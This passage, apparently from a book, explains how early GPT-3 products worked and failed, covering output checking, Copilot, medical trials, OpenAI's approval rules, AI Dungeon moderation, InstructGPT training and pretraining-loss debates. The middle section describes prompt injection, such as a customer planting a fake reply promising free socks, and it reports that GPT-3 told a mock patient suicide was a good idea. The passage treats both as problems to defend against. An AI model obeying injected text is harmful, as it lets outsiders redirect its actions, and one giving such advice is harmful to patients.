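$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

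With one good draft in five and a checker that accepts 90% of the good ones, the result depends heavily on its mistakes:

| Bad drafts accepted | Accepted drafts that are good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the checker accepts good and bad drafts equally often, so its choice is no better than a random one. Generating more drafts makes the checker more likely to accept at least one, but doesn't change the figures in the right-hand column.

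The work of checking varies by task. If one draft in five is good, a person reads five on average to find a good one. A slogan takes a few seconds to judge, so reading five is quicker than writing one. To check a drug dose, a doctor has to look it up, and then she no longer needs the draft.

Errors build up when a program acts on each completion without any check. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed only 36% of the time:

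$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36$$

For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.5% of the time. Suppose a perfect check catches every failed step and the program can retry it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and the chain succeeds 95% of the time with the same model. In practice, the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

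### Products that could tolerate bad output

In March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, that tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and that it generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Many people had found something to try, but these figures don't measure how much of the text was useful, since a product that generates five drafts for every one it uses adds all five to the word count.

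Many early products left the final choice to a user who could discard a bad result in seconds. TechTalks thought Copysmith's text still needed polishing but could save its customers work. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported "massive productivity improvements" in copywriting and summarising, but gave no measurements. Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for a fictional girl called Lucy, where an odd remark would do little harm and might even be entertaining.

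Other products limited what the model could produce. Algolia used GPT-3 to find the part of a publisher's or company's documents that answered a question, so readers could check the answer against the original. Algolia reported precision of at least 91% in tests on 2.1 million news articles, and said it answered complex questions four times as often as with BERT. These are the company's own figures for a product it was selling. Similarly, a program that uses the model to sort messages by department can reject any reply that isn't on its list of departments and send uncertain cases to a person. Staff who receive a message by mistake can forward it.

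### GitHub Copilot

Code suggestions suited this arrangement especially well. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, opened a preview of its Copilot programming assistant in June 2021. Copilot ran on a version of Codex, which was trained on code, so its success is only indirect evidence about davinci. It built a prompt from the code around the cursor and displayed the completion in grey. The programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or kept typing to dismiss it. Compilers and tests could then catch some mistakes in the accepted code.

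*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), by Albert Ziegler and colleagues, compared Copilot's usage records with survey answers from more than 2,000 users. These users accepted a little over a fifth of the suggestions, about the same share as the early user did with GPT-3's poems. The acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive they felt than the share of accepted code that survived later editing, perhaps because a suggestion that needs changes can still be a useful start.

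In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues timed 95 freelance programmers writing a small web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The estimated time saving was 56%, with a margin of error from 21% to 89%. The task was short and standard, and came with tests that showed whether the program worked. In a 2022 experiment with 24 participants, Priyan Vaithilingam and colleagues found no significant gain in speed or success, although most participants preferred Copilot to ordinary code completion. Some had trouble understanding and repairing Copilot's code.

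Users can also accept a bad suggestion without noticing. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming tasks in which a security flaw was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Such programs often work normally until somebody attacks them, so an ordinary test gives the programmer no reason to reject the code.

### A mock patient

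In 2020, the French health company Nabla tried GPT-3 on six medical uses, from booking appointments to diagnosis. *Doctor GPT-3* (Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire) reported problems even in the least sensitive ones. A patient gave 6 pm as the latest possible time for an appointment, and a few messages later GPT-3 suggested 7 pm. GPT-3 could find what the patient would pay for an X-ray in a four-page table of insurance benefits, but it couldn't add up the charges for several examinations.

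Other failures were dangerous. In a test of mental health support, GPT-3 told a mock patient that suicide was a good idea. According to *GPT-3 Is No MD*, it also missed a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the lungs, and suggested stretches for the symptoms.

Code around the model could have prevented the first two failures. A booking program can store the patient's cutoff time and offer only free times before it, and a few lines of code can add up charges. A filter might have blocked the reply about suicide and passed the conversation to a person. The missed embolism is harder to catch, because a checker would have to make the correct diagnosis itself.

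Riera and colleagues published only a handful of conversations and didn't report a failure rate, so their test can't show how often GPT-3 gave dangerous advice. Even a low rate would have been unacceptable in an unattended service. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a service that sends 10,000 replies a day sends about ten dangerous ones. At that rate, a trial of 300 replies has a 74% chance of finding none.

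The Nabla team compared GPT-3 with Eliza, a 1966 program that used fixed rules to imitate a therapist. Eliza was far less flexible, but its designers controlled everything it could write and could be certain none of it was harmful. The team did see one promising use for GPT-3, casual conversation with tired doctors at the end of the day.

### What OpenAI allowed

OpenAI's guidelines, which Riera and colleagues quote, classed healthcare as "high stakes" and listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. According to Packt's *Going live*, developers also needed OpenAI's approval before launching any application with more than five users, even if the users were all colleagues. OpenAI could revoke the access of anyone who launched without approval.

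Reviewers looked at who would use the application, how it might cause harm, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI thought tools that produced large amounts of text from any prompt were especially easy to misuse. It recommended human review, filters, monitoring, and limits on length and subject. On the review form, OpenAI asked for a video of the application, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input.

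Some of the rules were restrictive. OpenAI sometimes approved summarisers but limited their input to one paragraph, or 150 tokens, according to a guideline quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline*, a question on its developer forum. An answer in another forum thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, ruled out open-ended chatbots because users might become attached to them, misuse them or seek medical or legal advice. The shop's email assistant would have had a better chance of approval because it had a narrow purpose and an employee read every reply.

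One of OpenAI's precautions was to limit the length of completions, because it feared that people would generate long pieces of propaganda. OpenAI later reported that, in a pilot study, these limits had little effect on violations of its policies. The misuse it found included advertising for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies, neither of which requires long texts.

The company gradually replaced advance approval with monitoring. In November 2021, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for access and published a list of banned content, including political campaigning, spam and adult material. It banned adult material because its system couldn't reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones. According to OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the wait for approval ended in October 2022 and compulsory registration ended the following month.

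### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon was among the best-known GPT-3 products, and OpenAI had used it in its marketing. A player typed what a character did, and the game wrote what happened next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched the game on GPT-2 in December 2019 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Players could delete a bad continuation and try again, so weak writing mattered little. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but made an exception for Latitude.

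Latitude had fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on text adventures. The independent writer Gwern reports that a closer look at this data in May 2021 revealed very poor writing and scenes of rape, torture and child abuse. He blamed the data for several of the game's oddities, including unwanted characters who kept appearing in players' stories. Players got better results after a carefully written opening, perhaps because the model otherwise imitated the bad prose in its fine-tuning data.

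In early 2021, some AI Dungeon players were generating sexual stories about children. Accounts differ on who acted first. Wired reported that OpenAI discovered the stories through a new monitoring system and demanded immediate action. Latitude recalls in *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned of published stories of this kind and approached OpenAI. Latitude then had to choose between using OpenAI's filter, which it thought too strict for an adventure game, and quickly building its own.

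Latitude began testing its own moderation system on 26 April, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Players complained that even the phrase "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. The system automatically banned some players by mistake, and some lost their accounts over text the game had written. Latitude's staff also read flagged private stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. Latitude removed the unsafe fine-tuning data and trained a new model, but concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe text.

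Even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the content it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of passages break a rule, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 passages it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of its alarms are false. The player hardly notices a false alarm that only makes the program generate another passage, but one that leads to a ban or to a stranger reading a private story does real damage.

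Latitude ended manual review in August 2021. That month, in an announcement quoted by Techdirt, it said it had agreed with OpenAI to reduce incorrect flags and stop blocking players whose input triggered OpenAI's filter. AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?* describes a later design in which the game generates several possible responses and filters them, without penalizing the player.

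### Instructions and user text in one stream

Some people used AI Dungeon as a back door to GPT-3 by typing prompts that had nothing to do with adventures. Gwern reports that, to discourage this, the game used GPT-2 to generate its first response to any custom prompt. He called the players' tricks an early example of "prompt hacking".

Any application that inserted user text into a prompt was open to similar tricks. In Grinberg's chatbot, one line of code adds whatever the user types to the text containing the bot's opening lines. A customer of the shop could end her email with a fake label and a fake reply promising free socks, which would give the model another example to imitate.

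Databases had a similar problem. Programs pasted users' text into database commands, and attackers typed text that the database then ran as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. The database works out the structure of the command first, so nothing in the data can change it.

GPT-3 has no such step. Every token in the prompt passes through the same layers and can affect the result. The shop can't cut off the influence of the customer's text either, because the reply has to depend on it.

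The program can block the simplest fakes by deleting the shop's own labels from incoming emails, but it can't delete every instruction, because customers have good reasons to write things like "Please ignore my last email and cancel the order." Retrieved documents carry the same risk if outsiders can write in them, as with product reviews.

The makers of chat models now train them to give the developer's messages priority over the user's. This makes attacks less likely to work, but the model still predicts from all the text together. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

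Limiting what a program does with the model's output gives firmer protection. If the shop's program accepts only a department name, an attack can at worst send a message to the wrong department. In 2023, when OpenAI introduced models designed to call other programs, it advised developers to ask users for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Willison (2023) quoted this advice and pointed out that OpenAI was acknowledging prompt injection without using the term. In the shop's email assistant, the employee's approval gives the same protection if she reads the drafts properly.

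### Depending on one supplier

OpenAI could change its rules after a developer had built a product. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a forum user complained that OpenAI had disallowed an application halfway through development. NDTV describes Jason Rohrer's Project December, which let people design their own chatbots, including one that imitated a man's dead fiancée. OpenAI asked Rohrer to restrict the service and add automated monitoring. He refused the monitoring, and OpenAI ended his access.

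Latitude had less control over its players' data than it thought. In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from their stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling text for one of OpenAI's suppliers. The material included game data that reached the contractor without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

A product that was just a good prompt and a web page was also easy to copy. TechTalks pointed out that any improvement to GPT-3 would reach every competitor at the same time. In its view, companies needed something of their own, such as data. For example, OthersideAI, which turned short notes into full emails, was collecting sample emails from users. TechTalks speculated that OthersideAI might match each new request with the most relevant sample, much as the shop's program does.

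OpenAI also withdrew services that developers had built on. It presented the Answers and Classifications services as new in March 2021, announced their retirement in June 2022 and shut them down that December. Developers who used them then had to run their own search. For most of the Codex models, OpenAI lists a shutdown date only three days after the announcement. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. It still retires the tools around its models, and scheduled its services for storing and testing prompts to close on 30 November 2026.

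A replacement model can break a prompt even if it is better overall, because the best labels, examples and probability cut-offs depend on the model, as the WiC results showed. Model changes were sometimes hard to identify. CJW got worse poetry after an update to the Playground but could not tell whether OpenAI had also changed the model. The API response in Grinberg's example includes the exact model version, "davinci:2020-05-03", so a developer who recorded it might notice a new one.

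Latitude eventually changed its main supplier and redesigned AI Dungeon so that it no longer depended on a single one. A shop could prepare to switch suppliers by keeping its examples and test emails on its own computers and running them through each candidate model. Generating five drafts for each of 300 test emails would have cost about $10 at davinci's price in late 2022, probably much less than paying an employee to read them.

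## Training a purpose into the predictor

Products built on davinci got their purpose from the filters, checks and employees around the model. In 2020, Brown and colleagues had suggested that the model itself might need a purpose, writing that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. Researchers tried several ways of supplying a goal, from a long prompt that left the weights unchanged to training on the preferences of hired judges.

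### An assistant described in the prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried a prompt on text predictors that Anthropic had trained, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which a person asks an AI assistant for help and receives it. Two of the researchers wrote it quickly, before they had any tests to tune it against.

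The prompt improved the models' scores on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and larger models gained more. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in the prompt's 14 conversations, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. This fits the idea that a prompt selects a character, since somebody as considerate as this assistant would probably refuse. The prompt made small models worse at language and programming tests, presumably by confusing them, and made little difference to large ones.

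A developer could not have used this prompt with davinci because it is about 6,000 tokens long, three times what GPT-3's context window could hold. Anthropic's models had a window of 8,192 tokens. Even if GPT-3's window had been larger, the prompt alone would have added 36 cents to every request at davinci's price of $60 per million tokens.

Askell and colleagues removed that cost with a method they called context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicted with it. If *C* is the prompt and *X* is the text that follows, training reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities:

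$$D=\sum_X P_{\text{original}}(X\mid C)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{original}}(X\mid C)}{P_{\text{copy}}(X)}$$

Suppose the original answers a certain question helpfully 80% of the time with the prompt and 30% without it. The copy starts at 30%, so the gap is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. The gap reaches zero when the copy also answers helpfully 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations themselves worked less well. It trains the model to expect text like them, including their subjects and turns of phrase, whereas distillation copies only the prompt's effect on other text.

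Askell and colleagues still doubted that prompts would be enough. A prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of the people in its training text. A model imitating a human assistant may offer to book a flight, even though it can't. To be honest about its own abilities, a model needs information that none of those people had.

### Fine-tuning for one task

A developer could also change the weights for a single job. The shop from the earlier examples might collect 2,000 customer emails with the best replies its staff wrote, and continue training the model on them with the usual prediction loss. The model still learns to imitate, but every reply it imitates now meets the shop's standard. The prompt no longer needs its three sample emails, which took up 540 of its 950 tokens. It still needs the passage from the delivery policy, because the policy may change after training.

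OpenAI made GPT-3 fine-tuning generally available to its customers in December 2021. It reported that fine-tuning had raised one customer's share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%, but did not describe the task.

A better-documented case comes from Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the GSM8K word problems in 2021. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 problems with written solutions, and it solved about a third of new ones. They also trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. When the first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one, the score rose to about 55%. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding a verifier evidently helped more than making the model nearly 30 times larger.

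This kind of fine-tuning trains the model for one purpose at a time. A shop that also wants slogans and summaries has to collect examples of each, and the model may still respond to a customer's unexpected request with an imitation of a delivery email.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

OpenAI wanted a model that would follow whatever instruction a customer typed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-3 to do this, using prompts that customers had typed into its Playground. The result was called InstructGPT. About 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing and 11% for ideas, while only 3.5% asked for classification, a task common in benchmarks.

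Forty contractors supplied the human judgements. OpenAI recruited them through Upwork and Scale AI, which *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) calls "microtasking platforms", and chose them with a screening test. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Nearly all the prompts were in English. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing replies, so even a model that perfectly predicted one contractor's preferences would often have been wrong about another's.

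In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such replies. At the start the contractors had to write the prompts as well, because customers of the raw models seldom sent plain instructions, presumably having learned that they worked badly. After one pass through the data, the model began to get worse at predicting held-out replies, as measured by its loss, but OpenAI continued for 16 passes because people preferred the results.

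In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' replies to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which reads a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and gives the reply a score, *r*. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine replies give 36 comparisons. For a pair in which the contractor preferred reply *w* to reply *l*, the loss is

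$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1, and the reward model gives a 73% chance that a contractor would prefer the first. The loss is then 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Adding ten to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference.

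Comparing two replies is usually easier than writing an excellent one, and a comparison also shows what to avoid. Askell and colleagues found that training on comparisons worked much better than imitation when quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries. The choice of method made little difference when an answer was simply right or wrong.

The third stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote replies to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model had seen only certain kinds of reply, however, and might give high scores to strange text that no person would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage:

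$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the first-stage model, and β, which sets the strength of the penalty, was 0.02. Suppose training has doubled the probability of each token in a 100-token reply. The logarithm is then 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, and the penalty is 1.39. To offset the penalty, the reply has to score 1.39 points higher than the alternative, which means contractors would prefer it about 80% of the time.

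This training made the model worse at some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in ordinary text prediction during the third stage.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 took far less computation than its original training. OpenAI measured the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second completes in a day. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the first stage of fine-tuning took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning took 60, so the two later stages together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the cost of failed experiments.

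OpenAI's commercial models differed from those in the paper. According to its later list of models, OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 by a simpler method, using replies the contractors wrote and model replies they had given the top score.

### What the judges preferred

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data had played no part in training.

| Measure | InstructGPT, 175 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
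|---|---|---|
| Preferred, against GPT-3 with the bare prompt | 85% | 15% |
| Preferred, against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% | 29% |
| Replies that invent information absent from the source text | 21% | 41% |

The contractors even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to raw GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. The small model had far less knowledge, but it usually attempted the task. Much of the raw model's deficit came from not doing what the user wanted, as when it continued the French sentences instead of translating them.

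For a developer in 2020, the 71% win rate against few-shot davinci is the more useful figure, because a product would not have sent davinci a bare instruction. A general few-shot prompt nearly doubled the raw model's share of wins, and a prompt written for one task might have done better. InstructGPT spared developers the work of writing such prompts, and their customers didn't need to know about prompting.

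Most of the judges were people whose preferences had shaped InstructGPT, which could have biased the result, but contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Most of the test prompts also came from people who were already using early versions of InstructGPT, so Ouyang and colleagues ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for the raw models and got similar results.

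The choice of training tasks also mattered. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of benchmark tasks with instructions attached. Against the first-stage model, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, the FLAN version 30% and the T0 version 27%. Academic collections consist largely of tasks with short answers that a program can mark, whereas customers mostly wanted writing.

InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. It also wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. However, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text, and it did not do significantly better on tests of social bias.

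InstructGPT also made mistakes that an attentive person would not. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that experts disagreed and gave some of their reasons. Raw GPT-3 treated the same question as part of a quiz and wrote multiple-choice answers. InstructGPT's training had taught it to answer users, but not to point out when a question made no sense. It could also hedge at length on simple questions, and a shop still had to check its summaries because its invention rate was 21%.

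### Whether the training taught anything

InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of either. Raw GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks with a more careful prompt. Both facts suggest that the fine-tuning mostly made existing abilities easier to use.

The mathematics of the third stage points the same way. If training could find the exact best balance between reward and drift, the final probability of each reply would be

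$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula reweights the first-stage model's replies, so a reply with a probability of zero would stay at zero. But the reweighting can be enormous. With β at 0.02, a reply that scores one point higher than another has its relative odds multiplied by *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Reweighting could therefore turn a reply that the original model would practically never have produced into the usual one, and it would be odd to describe that as an ability the model already had.

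In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues tested how little training was enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the resulting model's answers, under the name LIMA, as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. The team concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little further training to present it well.

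Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues went further with URIAL, a method that changes no weights. They first compared base models with their chat versions, token by token. On average, the token that the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model produced was also the base model's most likely token 78% of the time, and was among its three most likely 92% of the time. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety warnings. The researchers then gave base models a short description of an assistant and three fixed examples. On the stronger models, this roughly matched the official chat versions, as judged by GPT-4.

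*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration. The method leaves a base model's weights unchanged and uses a second model to re-rank its most likely next tokens, but only where the base model is uncertain. With strong base models from the Qwen3 family, adjusting 20% of the tokens matched or beat the maker's own instruction-trained versions in several tests. This supports the idea of selection, because the method can choose only among tokens that the base model already considers likely. But the second model was as large as the base model and had been trained on scored replies, and the automatic judge came from the same series as the scorer used in that training.

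These results don't apply directly to davinci. LLaMA had trained on more than four times as much text as GPT-3. Recent base models have also trained on many chatbot transcripts from the web, so a conversation with a helpful AI assistant is now a familiar kind of document to them, whereas GPT-3's web pages came from 2019 and earlier. Judges who compare short answers may also reward style, which is the easiest thing to teach with 1,000 examples.

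Later reinforcement learning seems to have done much more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, Anthropic, 2026) compared several OpenAI models by their pretraining loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning, and by a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
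|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at prediction before their later training, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor than any of them but scored below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

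The comparison does not separate new abilities from better use of old ones. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so these models also spend more computation on each question. Yue and colleagues found that base models can solve many of the same kinds of problem given hundreds of attempts. LIMA and URIAL show that a model needs little training to answer like an assistant, while o3's results suggest that solving hard problems on the first attempt takes much more training.

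### A narrower range of answers

The reweighting formula also shows a drawback of this training. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to write either of two slogans, and the first scores 0.1 points higher, which means people would prefer it only 52.5% of the time. Because *e* raised to the power 0.1/0.02 is about 148, the model at the exact optimum would write the first slogan more than 99% of the time. Real training stops well short of the optimum but shifts the model in the same direction, so a developer who wants ten different slogans may get ten versions of the same one.

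*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human preferences makes output less varied, and asks whether it also makes models worse at predicting what people do. The study compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a further-trained model from the same maker, on predicting 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games.

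In one of the games, a seller sees whether a product is good or bad and sends the buyer a message about it. The buyer then decides whether to pay. The seller profits from every sale and so has a reason to lie. Over 20 rounds, the buyer learns how far to trust the messages. The researchers gave each model the history up to a decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". They measured how closely these probabilities tracked the choices people made.

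| Game | Base model better | Further-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

The prompt's layout was not the reason. The base models still won about five times as often whether both models in a pair received plain text or the chat layout, which the base models had never trained on.

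The pattern reversed in simpler situations. Further-trained models did better by about four to one on games played only once, and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training on approval shifts a model's predictions towards what people think one should do. Such predictions work for a single textbook decision, but by the tenth round people have grudges and reputations, and a model trained to be fair and sensible underestimates how much these matter.

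The totals count a base model's narrow wins the same as its large ones. The wins are also not independent, because 97 of the 235 comparisons involved models from the Qwen family. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so it is fairly safe to conclude that they win more often.

### Matched models on a hiring task

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied hiring decisions with invented candidates for 177 occupations. Each profile stated the candidate's qualifications, along with gender, race and whether the candidate was disabled. The study covered 29 models, including ten matched pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version. The reported changes in those pairs imply roughly these effects on a candidate's chance of selection, compared with an otherwise identical candidate:

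| Candidate | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Female, compared with male | 2.6% higher | 13.5% higher |
| Black, compared with White | 1.9% higher | 10% higher |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | 3.4% lower | 8.4% lower |

These numbers don't show that a base model would make a fair hiring tool. Across the whole study, qualifications explained almost none of the base models' choices, so most of those choices were close to random, and random choices would also treat every group equally. Instruction training increased the weight on the various qualifications by between 235% and 352%. The advantages for female and Black candidates grew by about 400%, and the disability penalty grew by 152%. Part of the amplification therefore comes from the models' choices depending more on the profile as a whole.

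The different directions need another explanation. Wang and colleagues examined the safety-related fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This imbalance fits the result, but the researchers did not retrain the model on balanced examples to see whether the penalty disappeared.

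The study also limits what one can conclude from the games. In earlier experiments, human employers received applications that differed only in a few personal details, and they gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black candidates and 41% fewer to disabled ones. The base models reproduced neither figure. A raw predictor does not automatically behave like the people who wrote its training text, especially when a prompt looks unlike anything they wrote.

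### When a raw predictor is the better tool

A base model suits jobs that need a sample of what people might write or do, where someone else judges the quality. An economist who wants to simulate a long negotiation has good reason to start with one, as does a novelist who wants 20 different openings and will keep one. A shop that wants the best reply to a customer, rather than a typical one, should use an instruction-trained model.

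Base models also remain useful where the probabilities matter more than the text. Kadavath and colleagues found that later training often makes a model's probabilities a poorer guide to whether its answers are right. A base model may therefore give better numbers for scoring how surprising a sentence is or ranking a fixed list of answers. This advantage has to be checked for each use, since Shapira and colleagues could not get usable probabilities from base models when they replaced structured prompts with looser wording.

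Most base models now serve as material for further training. A company that wants an unusual writing style can fine-tune a base model without first having to train out an assistant model's usual style. Researchers need base models as a baseline for seeing what later training changed. Since OpenAI withdrew davinci-002, people who want a raw predictor have had to rely mainly on models with downloadable weights, such as the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families in these studies. Running one takes more work than using an API, but no one can withdraw a copy that has been downloaded.

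### Has prediction reached its limits?

Brown and colleagues forecast in 2020 that scaling pure prediction would probably "hit limits" and that another approach would have to supplement it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put much more weight on prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argued that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He supported this with the prediction losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on held-out text from the company's own code, which are figures that companies rarely publish.

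*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026), a French report on the post, gives the main values. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| An unnamed recent model | about 0.76 | 47% |

A drop in loss per token from 0.91 to 0.76 adds up, making a typical 100-token piece of code *e*¹⁵, or about 3 million, times more probable. To predict code that well, a model has to keep track of what the program is for, which variables exist and what the programmer is likely to do next.

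Pretraining loss has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

Some of that could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, and that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code overstates their improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested downloadable models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to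 the results. This makes Ord's objection less likely to be right, though OpenAI's models may differ.

The same data also provide the best argument that prediction alone does not explain what models can do. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later training and from reasoning at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that faster progress roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Kaplan concluded from GPT-4o, o1 and o3 that a low loss suggests a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum.

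Ivanov tried to measure the two contributions separately. Using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he estimated how capability scores depended on the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. On this estimate, about half of the progress came from something other than better prediction, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

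The dispute matters in practice because Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think that existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They also point out that a company could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to every word containing it, so its loss is infinite even though it could be extremely capable.

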